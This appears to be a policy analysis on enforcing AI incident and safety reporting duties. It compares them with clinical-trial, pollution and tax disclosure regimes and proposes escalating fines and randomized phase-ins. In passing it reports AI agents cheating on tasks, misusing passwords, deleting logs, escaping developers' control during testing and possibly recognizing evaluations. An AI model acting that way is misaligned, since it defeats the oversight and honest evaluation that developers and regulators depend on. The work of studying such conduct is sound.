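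SB 813, in its original 2025 form, would have had the attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI models, and would have given developers of certified models some protection in lawsuits over injuries and property damage. Private certifiers might keep up with the technology better than a government office could. But if several compete for the same few customers, each has a reason to set easier standards than its rivals, and the legal protection makes an undemanding certificate more valuable. The attorney general could have withdrawn a certifier's approval, though probably only after something had gone wrong.

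A legislature could copy the Gujarat design by charging developers a fee, paying evaluators from that fund and having the regulator assign them at random. A second team would repeat a random sample of each evaluator's checks. Random assignment will achieve little while only a handful of organisations can do the work, but central payment and repeat checks could start with the evaluators already in place. Anthropic plans to publish its own proposal by 15 December on how governments could support resident evaluators, including their funding and independence.

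## Enforcing the duty to report

Auditors can check only what companies file, so when a company files nothing, somebody has to notice and make it file. US law allows heavy fines for clinical trial sponsors that don't report their results, yet many results still go unreported.

### Missing trial results in the United States

A sponsor that fails to post its results on ClinicalTrials.gov risks a fine of up to $10,000 a day, before adjustment for inflation, until it complies. In April 2026 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) announced that 29.6% of the trials very likely to be subject to mandatory reporting had no results in the registry. It had written on 30 March to more than 2,200 companies and researchers about more than 3,000 trials, asking them to comply voluntarily.

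These numbers are approximate. Some of the 3,000 trials may have results that the National Library of Medicine has not finished checking. The law firm King & Spalding's *FDA Reminds Sponsors and Researchers to Disclose Clinical Trial Results to ClinicalTrials.gov* (2026) also notes that the FDA did not disclose what period its analysis covered.

Even a weakly enforced law probably does some good. *Clinical trial reporting performance of thirty UK universities on ClinicalTrials.gov* looked at trials that ended more than 13 months before October 2020. About 90% had no results on the site, and the American law applied to only four of them. Some of these universities may have posted results elsewhere, in which case the comparison would exaggerate the law's effect. European rules do not seem to work better than the American ones. Pkhakadze (2026) reports in *Key Finding* that sponsors in Europe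 post only 48% of results on time and that regulators plan to enforce the rules.

The FDA first sends the sponsor a preliminary notice asking it to correct a possible violation. If the sponsor does not, the agency can send a formal notice, and if the sponsor has not corrected the violation within 30 days of that notice, the agency can impose a fine. Wicks and Clissold (2026), in *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn’t*, counted 232 preliminary notices since 2013 and eight formal ones since 2021.

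Five of the formal notices went to companies, two to individual doctors and one to a foundation. The table of notices on FDA's *ClinicalTrials.gov* page shows no fine for any of them. *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs* (Russo, 2026) reports that the agency sent two more noncompliance letters in October, to Duchesnay and Addex Pharma.

Universities Allied for Essential Medicines, a campaign group, petitioned the FDA to publish its preliminary notices and to fine sponsors that fail to comply. According to Citeline's *Clinical Trial Reporting*, the agency agreed to publish the notices but would not commit to fines, citing its discretion.

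People disagree about why so many results are missing. Marty Makary, the FDA's commissioner at the time of the March letters, accused companies of suppressing unfavourable results. Wicks and Clissold, lawyers in this field, think somebody usually missed a deadline, left the company or did not know the job was theirs. Sometimes the original sponsor no longer exists. Reminders should be enough for sponsors that forgot, but a company hiding a failed trial will ignore them unless it expects a penalty.

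### The expected cost of not reporting

The FDA has sent eight formal notices for 3,000 trials with missing results. If a sponsor with one such trial assumes that the FDA picks its targets at random, it would put its chance of receiving a notice at about 0.27%. A year of fines at $10,000 a day comes to $3.65 million, so the expected cost of not reporting for a year is about $9,700, which is less than one day's fine.

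Even this figure is probably too high, because it assumes that every notice leads to a full year of fines, and none of the eight had led to any. The eight notices were also spread over about five years, so the chance of receiving one in any given year is closer to 0.05%, and the expected cost is about $2,000. These estimates could also be too low, because some of the 3,000 trials may not be violations. If only half are, each real violator faces twice the risk.

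A sponsor can avoid the fine by preparing its results but posting them only if it receives a formal notice, which gives it 30 days to do so.

Raising the maximum fine would not help much while the agency so rarely threatens to impose it. A small daily charge that every late sponsor had to pay would be a stronger incentive. At $100 a day, the charge would reach $36,500 after a year, almost four times the expected cost of the existing fine.

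### Trackers, letters and grants

The University of Oxford's Bennett Institute runs a public tracker because the FDA does not publicly track compliance. The tracker, *Who's sharing their clinical trial results?*, lists each overdue trial and how many days late it is, ranks sponsors, and adds up the fines the government could have imposed. Outsiders can build such a list cheaply, but they have to work out for themselves which trials the law covers. In February 2020 a federal court extended the duty to trials from 2007 to 2017, and the study of UK universities found that the tracker did not yet include those trials in October 2020.

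UAEM used the tracker to choose 39 sponsors with poor records and pressed them to report. UAEM's *FDAAA 801 Compliance Outreach and Impact Analysis* (2026) reports that their compliance improved by an average of 2.17% between December 2025 and March 2026. Several improved notably, while others did not change or got worse. UAEM does not describe a comparison group, so the sponsors might have improved by as much without the campaign. Even if the campaign caused all of the improvement, the gain is small for sponsors chosen because they had left so much unreported.

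Greenberg Traurig, another law firm, notes that the government can also withhold grants from sponsors that do not report. Universities and hospitals depend on this money, so losing it could worry them more than a fine that is never imposed, but the penalty would not affect a drug company that takes no grants. Most large AI developers want government customers, so the nearest equivalent would be to bar companies with overdue reports from winning new public contracts.

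### Romania's missing penalty

Romania had no specific penalty for failing to publish a country-by-country tax report, and only about a fifth of the foreign groups expected to file did so. The missing penalty cannot explain the whole shortfall, because the duty was also new to companies and the estimate of how many groups had to file may be too high.

The American trial results suggest that a fine in the law would not have been enough. Better evidence should come in 2027, after companies across the EU have filed their first reports. Member states set their own penalties for breaching the directive, so researchers will be able to compare filing rates under different penalties, though countries will also differ in how closely they check compliance.

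### AI penalties and who can seek them

The American AI laws set penalties that are small for the companies they cover. California's bill originally allowed penalties of up to $10 million per violation, but legislators cut the maximum to $1 million before passing the bill, according to the California State Assembly. The table compares the maximum penalties with the annual revenue of two hypothetical developers, the first just large enough for California's penalty to apply.

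| Maximum penalty | Developer with $500 million in revenue | Developer with $20 billion in revenue |
|---|---|---|
| **California: $1 million per violation** | 0.2% | 0.005% |
| **New York and Illinois: $3 million for a repeat violation** | 0.6% | 0.015% |
| **EU: 3% of worldwide turnover, or €15 million if higher** | About 3% | 3% |

The larger developer earns $1 million in less than half an hour. A penalty in California would matter to that company mainly because of the publicity.

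Under California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, a developer can owe a penalty for failing to publish a required document, making a false statement, failing to report an incident or breaking its own safety framework. The amount depends on the severity of the violation and, unlike the fine for missing trial results, does not grow each day. If a court counts an unreported incident as a single violation, the maximum penalty does not increase however long the developer delays reporting it.

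Only the attorney general can sue over a breach of the law, as National Law Review points out, so a company whose servers an AI agent has damaged cannot sue under it. Whistleblowers can sue to enforce their own protections, but Regulatory Oversight (2025) notes that they can win only court orders and legal fees. If the attorney general chooses not to seek penalties, as the FDA has, nobody else can seek them.

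### Accusations and lawsuits in 2026

In February, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without extra safeguards that the company's own framework required. OpenAI disputed the accusation, and Fortune (2026) reports that the disagreement was partly about whether the model was autonomous enough for those safeguards to apply. The Midas Project argued that if the rules were unclear, OpenAI should have clarified them before the release. The attorney general's office would not say whether it was investigating.

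The dispute shows a weakness in penalizing companies for breaking promises they wrote themselves. A precise promise is easy to enforce, so a cautious lawyer will prefer a vague one. Legislators could reduce the incentive to be vague by requiring a developer to file its interpretation of any unclear commitment before it releases a model, and holding it to that interpretation.

The biggest case so far concerns the Hugging Face break-in. California had decided that SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report it. In August, a coalition of 15 states demanded information from OpenAI (Pennsylvania Attorney General, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*). California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, then opened a formal investigation. He announced a subpoena at the end of September (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta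 Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026).

California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November. The heading of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's general laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and tested dangerous models without proper oversight. He also says the company told his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. SB 53's narrow definition of an incident would probably have excluded most of these events, so the state might never have heard of them without an investigation.

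Bonta says his office could not get a full account even with subpoenas. According to the complaint, OpenAI sent little more than public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. OpenAI replied that it had engaged constructively with his office, and that the suit singled it out over a problem every major AI lab has identified (Barmann (2026), in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*). If the reporting law had required a standard record of each loss of control, the two sides would have had less to argue about.

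Private groups have also gone to court. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) sets out a November suit in which four nonprofits seek a court order, rather than money, against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. The case concerns the danger of the technology more than missing reports, but it shows that California's general business law may let outsiders sue where SB 53 does not.

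Developers can also challenge a reporting law in court. xAI sued to block AB 2013, California's law on training data, arguing that it exposes trade secrets and violates free speech. According to Sokhansanj, the state had not yet enforced the law, but OpenAI and Anthropic had already published the information it requires. Similar arguments could threaten other AI disclosure mandates.

### Making a missing report hard to ignore

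A regulator has a much easier job with frontier developers than with thousands of trial sponsors, because there are only a handful of large developers and most of their deadlines are predictable. The register proposed above would already hold the dates for framework reviews, quarterly summaries and follow-up reports on incidents. The regulator could use it to publish a list of overdue reports automatically every morning, so no official would have to decide whether to name a company.

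The list would have to separate reports that a developer has not filed from those still under review, a distinction missing from the FDA's count of 3,000 trials. It should also show any extension. Trial sponsors can request an extension for good cause, such as a natural disaster, but only before the deadline. The same rule should apply to AI developers.

Fines could then rise with the delay, as in this possible schedule.

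| When | What happens |
|---|---|
| **Day 1 after the deadline** | The developer and the missing report appear on the public list |
| **Day 8** | A daily charge of 0.001% of annual revenue begins |
| **Day 31** | The daily charge doubles, and the developer cannot win new public contracts until it files |
| **Day 91** | The attorney general must sue or publish the reasons for not suing |
| **At any time, for a knowingly false report or a concealed incident** | The attorney general can seek up to 3% of annual revenue |

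Suppose Larkfield has $2 billion in annual revenue and files a report 45 days late. It pays $20,000 a day for 23 days and $40,000 a day for 15, a total of $1.06 million. A company with ten times the revenue would pay ten times as much. A minimum charge of, say, $1,000 a day would apply to a laboratory with no revenue. The developer could appeal and get a refund if it won, but charges would continue to accrue during the appeal, so it would gain nothing by prolonging the case.

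A company might file an empty or careless report to stop the charges. The register can reject forms with blank fields, and the penalty for knowingly false reports should deter the worst abuses, but someone still has to read the remaining reports to find the careless ones.

Each developer should also name one senior person as the AI officer responsible for its reports, and a deputy. The trial law already assigns every trial a "responsible party", but this is often a whole company, and Wicks and Clissold's account suggests that the task gets overlooked there. If the AI officer leaves, the developer should name a successor within ten days, and the chief executive should be responsible until then. The officer should face personal penalties only for knowingly filing something false or hiding an incident. Otherwise the company could blame a junior manager for a decision its directors made.

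Outsiders could help with the simplest cases, in which a company files no report. The 1986 act behind the Toxics Release Inventory lets citizens sue a plant that has not filed its form. The Supreme Court limited this right in 1998, when it ruled that an environmental group could not sue a company that had filed its overdue forms before the case began. Even that limited right would be useful for AI reports, because a company that files to avoid a lawsuit has still produced the report the law requires.

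None of this will reveal an incident that a developer has hidden, because the register can list only reports that someone knows are due. Suppose Larkfield believes that reporting a break-in would cost it $50 million in lost contracts and that it has a 10% chance of being caught if it stays silent. The fine would have to exceed $500 million to make silence more expensive than reporting, but 3% of Larkfield's revenue is only $60 million. If reports from protected staff and victims, along with cloud providers' logs, raised the chance of discovery to 90%, a fine of about $56 million would be enough.

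## Judging whether conduct changed

Suppose a state collects AI incident reports for three years, and the number of reports falls by half. Developers may have made their agents safer, but they may also have monitored them less closely or classified more events as minor. Even if the agents did get safer, better training methods could be the cause rather than the reporting requirement. Researchers have spent decades trying to distinguish between such explanations for the older tax, pollution and clinical trial mandates.

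### Why a falling total proves little

The Toxics Release Inventory is best known for a large fall in reported releases. EPA's *Introduction to the 2023 TRI National Analysis* reports a 54% drop over 25 years, during which the American economy grew by 75%. Part of that drop came from plants falling below the reporting thresholds or changing how they estimated releases, rather than from plants releasing less.

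The real part of the decline may have had causes other than disclosure. According to EPA, metal mines contributed most to the decline in the ten years to 2022 by disposing of less waste on land, and electric utilities drove the fall in air releases. A mine's waste depends heavily on how much rock it digs, and many utilities were replacing coal with cheaper gas. Door County Pulse's *Toxic Chemical Releases Fell 56 Percent* quotes an EPA official who credited regulators and the companies they regulate for the 56% fall in air releases between 2005 and 2015.

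The total can also rise when pollution does not. When seven more industries began to report for 1998, the national total nearly tripled to 7.3 billion pounds. Moulton and colleagues quote the EPA's head at the time as saying that manufacturers' releases had fallen by 90 million pounds that year.

To judge whether a mandate changed companies' conduct, researchers have to estimate what companies would have done without it. That is especially hard for toxic releases, because nobody tracked them nationally before the inventory began.

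### Two ways to estimate the effect

One method, called difference-in-differences, compares how much companies covered by a mandate change after it begins with how much uncovered companies change over the same period. Suppose the average covered plant releases 100 tons of pollution in the year before a mandate and 60 tons three years later, while the average uncovered plant goes from 100 tons to 75. Covered plants would probably have cut about 25 tons anyway, so the estimated effect of the mandate is 15 tons of the 40-ton cut.

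This calculation works only if both groups would have changed by the same amount without the mandate. If the covered plants were already cleaning up faster, perhaps because air regulators were pressing them harder, the mandate's estimated effect will include a trend that started earlier. Researchers therefore check whether the two groups changed at similar rates in the years before the mandate.

The other method, called a regression discontinuity design, compares companies just above a reporting threshold with companies just below it. A group with €760 million in revenue must file a country-by-country tax report and one with €740 million need not, but the two are probably similar in many other ways. If the tax rates companies pay jump at the €750 million threshold, the reporting duty is a likely cause.

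Comparing companies just above and just below a revenue threshold for reporting can mislead if companies hold down their revenue to avoid reporting, or if another rule starts at the same threshold, as the global minimum tax now does. The comparison also measures the effect only on companies near the threshold, and a company with €50 billion in revenue may respond differently.

### Toxic releases

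Plants below the inventory's thresholds don't report their releases, so researchers usually can't compare them with plants that do. Some have instead studied what happened when the EPA extended the duty to report.

In 1995 the list of chemicals that plants had to report roughly doubled. Bennear and colleagues compared later trends in releases of the new chemicals with trends for the older ones at the same plant. If having to report a chemical prompts managers to look for easy cuts, releases of the new chemicals should have fallen faster, because plants had already had years to make those cuts in the older ones. The researchers usually found no statistically significant difference, and only a couple of industries showed a small improvement.

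They also studied the lower reporting thresholds for mercury and lead. Plants that reported mercury for the first time did no better than plants that had reported it before. Lead releases often rose at first-time reporting plants relative to plants that had already been reporting, the opposite of what the team expected.

These findings, which the team called preliminary in 2008, do not show that the inventory failed. A plant that installed a condenser in 1990 to capture one solvent may also have captured others that were not yet on the list. Comparing chemicals within the plant would miss that benefit, as well as any cuts the plant made before its first report on a new chemical. Bennear and colleagues add that the largest response may have come when the inventory began, which a study of later changes cannot detect.

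Bui and Helgeson (2007), in *Disclosure as a Regulatory Instrument for the Environment*, tried to rule out other explanations for the fall in reported releases among makers of printed circuit boards. Between 1988 and 2003, the industry's reported releases of chemicals that were listed throughout fell by more than 96%. Lower production cannot explain most of this, since releases per board also fell, from 0.03 pounds to 0.004. Plants that left the register had started out almost three times as dirty as those that remained, so their departure lowered the total. But the 24 plants that stayed in the data for the whole period cut their releases by 83%.

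Other pollution laws also contributed to the fall in releases. Plants in counties that failed national air-quality standards faced stricter controls, and they released over 10,600 pounds a year less than plants elsewhere. But the plants elsewhere later caught up. Their average air releases fell from about 47,000 pounds in 1990 to about 1,700 in 2003, while the average in the stricter counties fell from about 11,000 to about 1,900. Because the stricter controls did not apply to the plants that caught up, Bui and Helgeson infer that disclosure, helped by state goals for cutting releases, caused a significant part of the improvement.

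They reached this conclusion by ruling out other explanations, but they could not rule out all of them. All the plants in the data had to report, so the data cannot show what would have happened without the inventory. Better production equipment could have made the whole industry cleaner. The groups also changed over time. The 1990 average for the less regulated counties comes from 17 plants and the 2003 average from 42, and some counties may have switched groups as their air improved.

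*How firms respond to mandatory information disclosure* (Doshi, Dowell and Toffel, 2013) used an expansion of the chemical list to study which plants improved fastest. Plants near their company's headquarters or near other plants with the same owner did particularly well. In The Regulatory Review's *Toxics Release Inventory* (2012), Toffel and Dowell suggest that these plants could draw on expertise nearby, and that a company cares more about its reputation where it has several sites. Large plants improved more slowly than small ones in places with few other businesses, probably because a dominant local employer can resist pressure.

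Doshi and colleagues also found that plants owned by private companies did better than plants owned by publicly traded ones. Bui and Helgeson similarly found that circuit board plants with publicly traded owners were dirtier and improved no faster. Both results count against the theory that worried shareholders drive the clean-up. But Doshi and colleagues compared reporting plants with one another, so their study shows which plants responded most but doesn't measure the mandate's overall effect.

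The effect on regulators is easier to test, because inspection records exist for plants whether or not they report to the inventory. *Bureaucratic response to performance information* (Li, 2023) found that inspections under the Clean Air Act, the main federal law on air pollution, rose significantly at plants that started to report. *Increased transparency can empower regulators to look more closely* (Li, 2024) puts the increase at 27% relative to plants that did not have to disclose. The increase was much larger at plants with worse records. It was no larger in places with higher voter turnout or education, where residents might be expected to complain more, so Li concludes that inspectors were responding to new information rather than public pressure.

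An earlier version of this research, the conference abstract *Information Disclosure and Regulatory Activities* (Li, 2019), reported the opposite result, that regulators significantly reduced their activity at plants that disclosed. The outcome was "regulatory activities" in the abstract and inspections in the article, which may explain part of the reversal. The published article is the better guide, but the reversal shows how much a result can depend on researchers' choices during analysis. More inspections also don't necessarily mean less pollution.

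### Confidential tax reports

Researchers can calculate a company's overall tax rate from its accounts whether or not it files country-by-country reports, so they can use both methods. Joshi (2020), in *Does Private Country-by-Country Reporting Deter Tax Avoidance and Income Shifting?*, did so for the confidential reports that large EU groups have filed since 2016. She found the effective tax rates of covered companies rose by 1 to 2 percentage points. Companies also seemed to shift less profit for tax reasons, but only from 2018, and she judged that effect limited so far. Hugger (2019), in *The Impact of Country-by-Country Reporting on Corporate Tax Avoidance*, used a before-and-after comparison and found a rise of about one percentage point.

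Tuinsma, De Witte and colleagues (2023), in *Effects of Corporate Transparency on Tax Avoidance*, estimated a much larger effect. They studied EU multinationals with revenue within about €184 million of the €750 million threshold, and estimated that reporting raised tax rates by 5 to 6 percentage points. Tax rates showed no such jump at the threshold before 2016, and there was no sign that companies had held down their revenue to avoid reporting.

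The effect varied with how companies had been avoiding tax.

| Company before 2016 | Estimated change in tax rate |
|---|---|
| **High tax rate, no tax haven subsidiaries** | −0.8 points, not significant |
| **High tax rate, tax haven subsidiaries** | −0.5 points, not significant |
| **Low tax rate, no tax haven subsidiaries** | +6.2 points |
| **Low tax rate, tax haven subsidiaries** | +1.5 points, weakly significant |

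Tuinsma and colleagues explain this pattern by assuming that a company weighs the tax it could save against the risk of getting caught. Confidential reports raise that risk enough to deter companies that are moderately inclined to avoid tax. The most aggressive companies, with subsidiaries in tax havens, still find avoidance worthwhile and mostly continue.

The estimates of 1 and 6 points differ partly because they describe different companies. A before-and-after comparison can include very large companies whose tax planning was already familiar to officials, so a new report would affect them less. Joshi's own threshold comparison also gave 5 to 6 points, according to Tuinsma and colleagues, though with a wide margin of error.

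Chance may account for much of the remaining gap. Tuinsma and colleagues' simplest calculation gives an estimate of 5.4 points, plus or minus about 6, so a true effect of 1 or 2 points would also fit. The margin of error is narrow only after they adjust for lasting differences between companies. The four estimates in the table are also hard to reconcile with the overall result, because they average only about 1.7 points when weighted by number of observations. Separate estimates need not average exactly to the overall one, but a difference this large suggests that 6 points is too high even near the threshold.

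The difference matters for tax revenue. Tuinsma and colleagues apply 6 percentage points to the profits of all the covered companies in their sample and get €26 billion a year, though they warn readers not to rely on the exact estimate. At 1 to 2 points, the same calculation gives about €4 billion to €9 billion.

### Public tax reports by banks

Studies of the public reports EU law requires from banks disagree about whether overall tax avoidance fell. In a 2019 study, later published as *Financial Transparency to the Rescue* (2021), Overesch and Wolff found that multinational banks' tax expense rose relative to that of banks outside the mandate, and that the increase was larger for banks that did a lot of business in tax havens.

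In *Does Public Country-by-Country Reporting Deter Tax Avoidance and Income Shifting?*, Joshi, Outslay and colleagues (2020) examined the same law. Tuinsma and colleagues report that the study found banks shifted less income for tax reasons but did not reduce their overall tax avoidance. Both can be true because a bank can stop booking profits in a tax haven and keep its tax bill down in other ways. The study conflicts with Overesch and Wolff's on how the law affected banks' total tax bills.

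The choice of comparison group may partly explain this. Multinational banks differ from domestic ones in many ways besides their reporting duties. Many banks made huge losses in the 2008 financial crisis and could deduct them from later taxable profits. If multinational banks used up those losses sooner than domestic ones, their tax would have risen faster even without the mandate. Overesch and Wolff tried several comparison groups, including companies in other industries, which reduces this problem but cannot remove it.

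The effect of a public report may also fade once journalists stop reading it, so studies of different years could reach different answers and both be right.

Banks with large tax haven operations responded most to public reporting, while companies with tax haven subsidiaries and low tax rates responded little to confidential reporting. Tuinsma and colleagues argue that public scrutiny could deter the companies that confidential reporting did not. The contrast is consistent with their argument but is not strong evidence for it, because banks differ from other companies in too many ways.

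### When disclosure does harm

A mandate can improve the figure companies report while leaving something else no better, or even worse. In *Information Disclosure Policy*, Bae, Wilcoxen and Popp studied states that selected and published inventory data for their own residents. In those states, the pounds of chemicals released fell, but the risk to health hardly changed. That could happen if plants cut their heaviest releases first and left the most dangerous ones alone.

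Companies can also move the activity somewhere the reports don't cover, as the power companies with exempt plants may have done. Tang (2015), in *Pollution Havens and the Trade in Toxic Chemicals*, looked for this in American trade records from 1989 to 2006. After the inventory listed a chemical, its total imports did not change significantly compared with other chemicals, but more of those imports came from poorer countries. Exports fell, which may mean American factories were making less. Tang could match only 28 newly listed chemicals to import records and 11 to export records, and trade figures don't show how much pollution moved. Still, a fall in American releases would overstate the benefit if poorer countries took on some of the pollution.

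Officials may also shift their enforcement effort. *Undisclosed Pollution* covers 180 counties along 20 major rivers in China. After the country introduced environmental disclosure, water pollution fell in counties that were not downstream, but downstream counties attracted more polluting companies and discharged more wastewater. The study attributes this partly to local governments strategically adjusting their enforcement.

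Tax reports led to another unintended response. Tuinsma and colleagues cite research by Olbert and De Simone, who found that companies covered by confidential reporting closed subsidiaries in tax havens but expanded their real business in low-tax European countries. A report that compares profits with staff looks better if a company moves its profits to where its staff are, but also if it moves its staff to where tax is low.

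An AI developer has a limited number of people who can find and fix dangerous behaviour. If a law requires it to publish results on hacking but not on manipulating users, managers have a reason to move engineers from reducing manipulation to reducing hacking. The published results would improve, but nobody outside the company would see whether manipulation had got worse.

### Why AI mandates are harder to test

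Tuinsma and colleagues had 760 yearly records from companies near the threshold they studied. Only one or two AI developers are likely to be near California's $500 million revenue threshold in any year, which is far too few to compare developers just above it with those just below.

A before-and-after comparison has the same problem. Suppose researchers can study five covered developers and two uncovered ones. Even the strongest result, in which the two uncovered developers improve least, would happen by chance about 5% of the time, because there are 21 ways to choose two companies out of seven. Testing more models from each developer helps less than it seems, because each developer's models share staff and training methods.

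Comparing developers that publish a lot with those that publish little would be an unreliable way to judge whether disclosure changed their conduct. Aboud, Eliwa and colleagues (2025), in *Public country-by-country reporting, tax avoidance and the cost of equity capital*, found that the more tax companies avoided, the less they voluntarily disclosed about where they operated. Likewise, cautious AI developers may be more willing to publish their safety results, so an evaluator could mistake their caution for an effect of disclosure.

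Companies also change their conduct before a reporting duty begins. Soffe and Incerti saw tax rates rise at some companies under heavy media scrutiny years before most public reports were due. Several AI developers published safety frameworks before California required them, and others may have changed their practices while the bill was still in the legislature. A study that starts in December 2025 would miss those changes.

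A mandate may affect even a company that already publishes. In *How Voluntary Disclosers Respond to Mandatory Reporting*, Grewal found that companies that had voluntarily disclosed their greenhouse gas emissions cut them after reporting became compulsory. The change in a company's ranking once others had to report predicted its later cuts. An AI developer that has published its test results for years could similarly learn that it is doing worse than its rivals.

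The hardest problem may be that three state laws, the EU's enforcement powers and the White House accord all arrive between January 2026 and January 2027. If AI agents behave better in 2027, researchers will struggle to say which of these was responsible, or whether the Hugging Face break-in and the lawsuits after it mattered more.

### Building a comparison into the law

Legislators can solve part of this problem by starting different parts of a duty at different times. A regulator could then compare kinds of misbehaviour within the same developer, as Bennear and colleagues compared chemicals within the same plant.

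An outside laboratory could measure 40 kinds of misbehaviour by AI agents, such as using a password without permission or deleting a log. The regulator would pick 20 by lottery. Developers would have to publish their own results and fixes for those 20 from January 2028, and for the other 20 from January 2030. The laboratory would measure all 40 throughout. Serious incidents would stay outside the lottery because the state needs to hear about them immediately.

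New laws, lawsuits and better training methods should affect both halves about equally, so they are unlikely to explain a large gap between them. But the size of the gap can be misleading, as these invented results show.

| Average rate of misbehaviour | Before the duty | After, if developers keep working on everything | After, if they neglect what they need not report |
|---|---|---|---|
| **20 reported kinds** | 10% | 6% | 6% |
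| **20 unreported kinds** | 10% | 9% | 12% |
| **Gap** | 0 points | 3 points | 6 points |
| **All 40 kinds** | 10% | 7.5% | 9% |

If developers keep working on all 40 kinds, the unreported kinds fall by one point because of general progress, and the mandate accounts for the other three points of improvement in the reported kinds. If developers neglect the unreported kinds, the gap between the two groups doubles, but the overall result is worse. Publishing only the gap would make the more harmful outcome look like the greater success, so a regulator should also publish the average for all 40.

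The gap can also understate the mandate's effect. Training an agent not to misuse passwords may also make it less likely to delete logs, just as one condenser can capture several solvents. The mandate would then have improved both behaviours, but the comparison would count only the difference between the two improvements. The regulator could limit this problem by grouping closely related behaviours and assigning each group by lot.

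### Measuring outcomes without the developers' reports

A test of this kind needs measurements that do not come from the companies being tested. One possible source is the *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (2026), which the security startup Gray Swan began publishing in early December 2026. It shows how often AI agents cheat on tasks in 25 scenarios that Gray Swan runs itself.

| Model | Share of runs in which it cheated |
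|---|---|
| **OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra** | 0.8% |
| **Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2** | 4.1% |
| **Google's Gemini 4 Neon** | 8.0% |
| **Grok 4.7** | 50.9% |
| **Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash** | 62.8% |

The tracker began too late to give a baseline for California's SB 53, but it could provide a year of results before Illinois requires audits in January 2028. It could also provide a baseline for any stronger law that California passes in the meantime. Illinois's audits will start for all large developers at once, so a change in conduct after that date would be weaker evidence of the audits' effect than a difference between a randomly chosen half of developers that was audited and a half that was not.

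Google's two models differ by almost 55 points, so evaluators could reach opposite conclusions about the company depending on which one they used. The plan should specify in advance which model to test, for example each developer's most widely used model on the first day of every quarter. It should also set the number of runs. A laboratory would need about 1,100 independent runs before and 1,100 after to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 4% to 2%. Repeated runs of the same scenario are not fully independent, so it would need more than that in practice.

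Developers could also train their models to do well in these particular scenarios, so the laboratory should keep some scenarios secret and replace them regularly. When it introduces new scenarios, it should run the old models on them too, so that a harder test is not mistaken for worse behaviour. The plan also needs other measures, because cheating is only one kind of misconduct and models may recognize a test.

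| Outcome | Who measures it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| **Cheating and other misbehaviour in secret scenarios** | A laboratory that the developers do not pay | Models may recognize the test |
| **Days between a break-in and the victim learning of it** | Owners of breached systems, from their own logs | Some victims never find out |
| **Share of staged attacks that reach model weights** | Government security testers | Real attackers may use other methods |
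| **Safety commitments that the developer kept** | Evaluators assigned by the regulator | Developers may write easier commitments |
| **Investigations that began with a report** | An auditor of the regulator's records | More investigations may not make models safer |

The regulator should publish its evaluation plan before the reporting duty begins, including the main outcome, the comparison and the smallest improvement that would justify the cost. Almost half of the later heart trials that Kaplan and Irvin studied found a benefit on some measure other than the main one. With five outcomes and several ways to count each, both supporters and opponents of an AI mandate will probably find a result that supports their view.

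The law should also set a review date. If the duty starts in January 2028, the laboratory could collect baseline results throughout 2027 and measure outcomes for the next three years, and the review could take place in early 2031. Someone outside the office that runs the reporting system should conduct the review, because that office has an interest in the result.

A finding of no clear effect should not automatically end the duty, because a study of five developers could easily miss a useful improvement. Bennear and colleagues also point out that disclosure can be worthwhile without changing companies' performance if it helps governments decide where to focus their effort. The review could consider each reporting requirement separately. If a requirement had no detectable effect on conduct and no regulator, evaluator or researcher had used the information reported in three years, the requirement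 would lapse unless the legislature voted to keep it.
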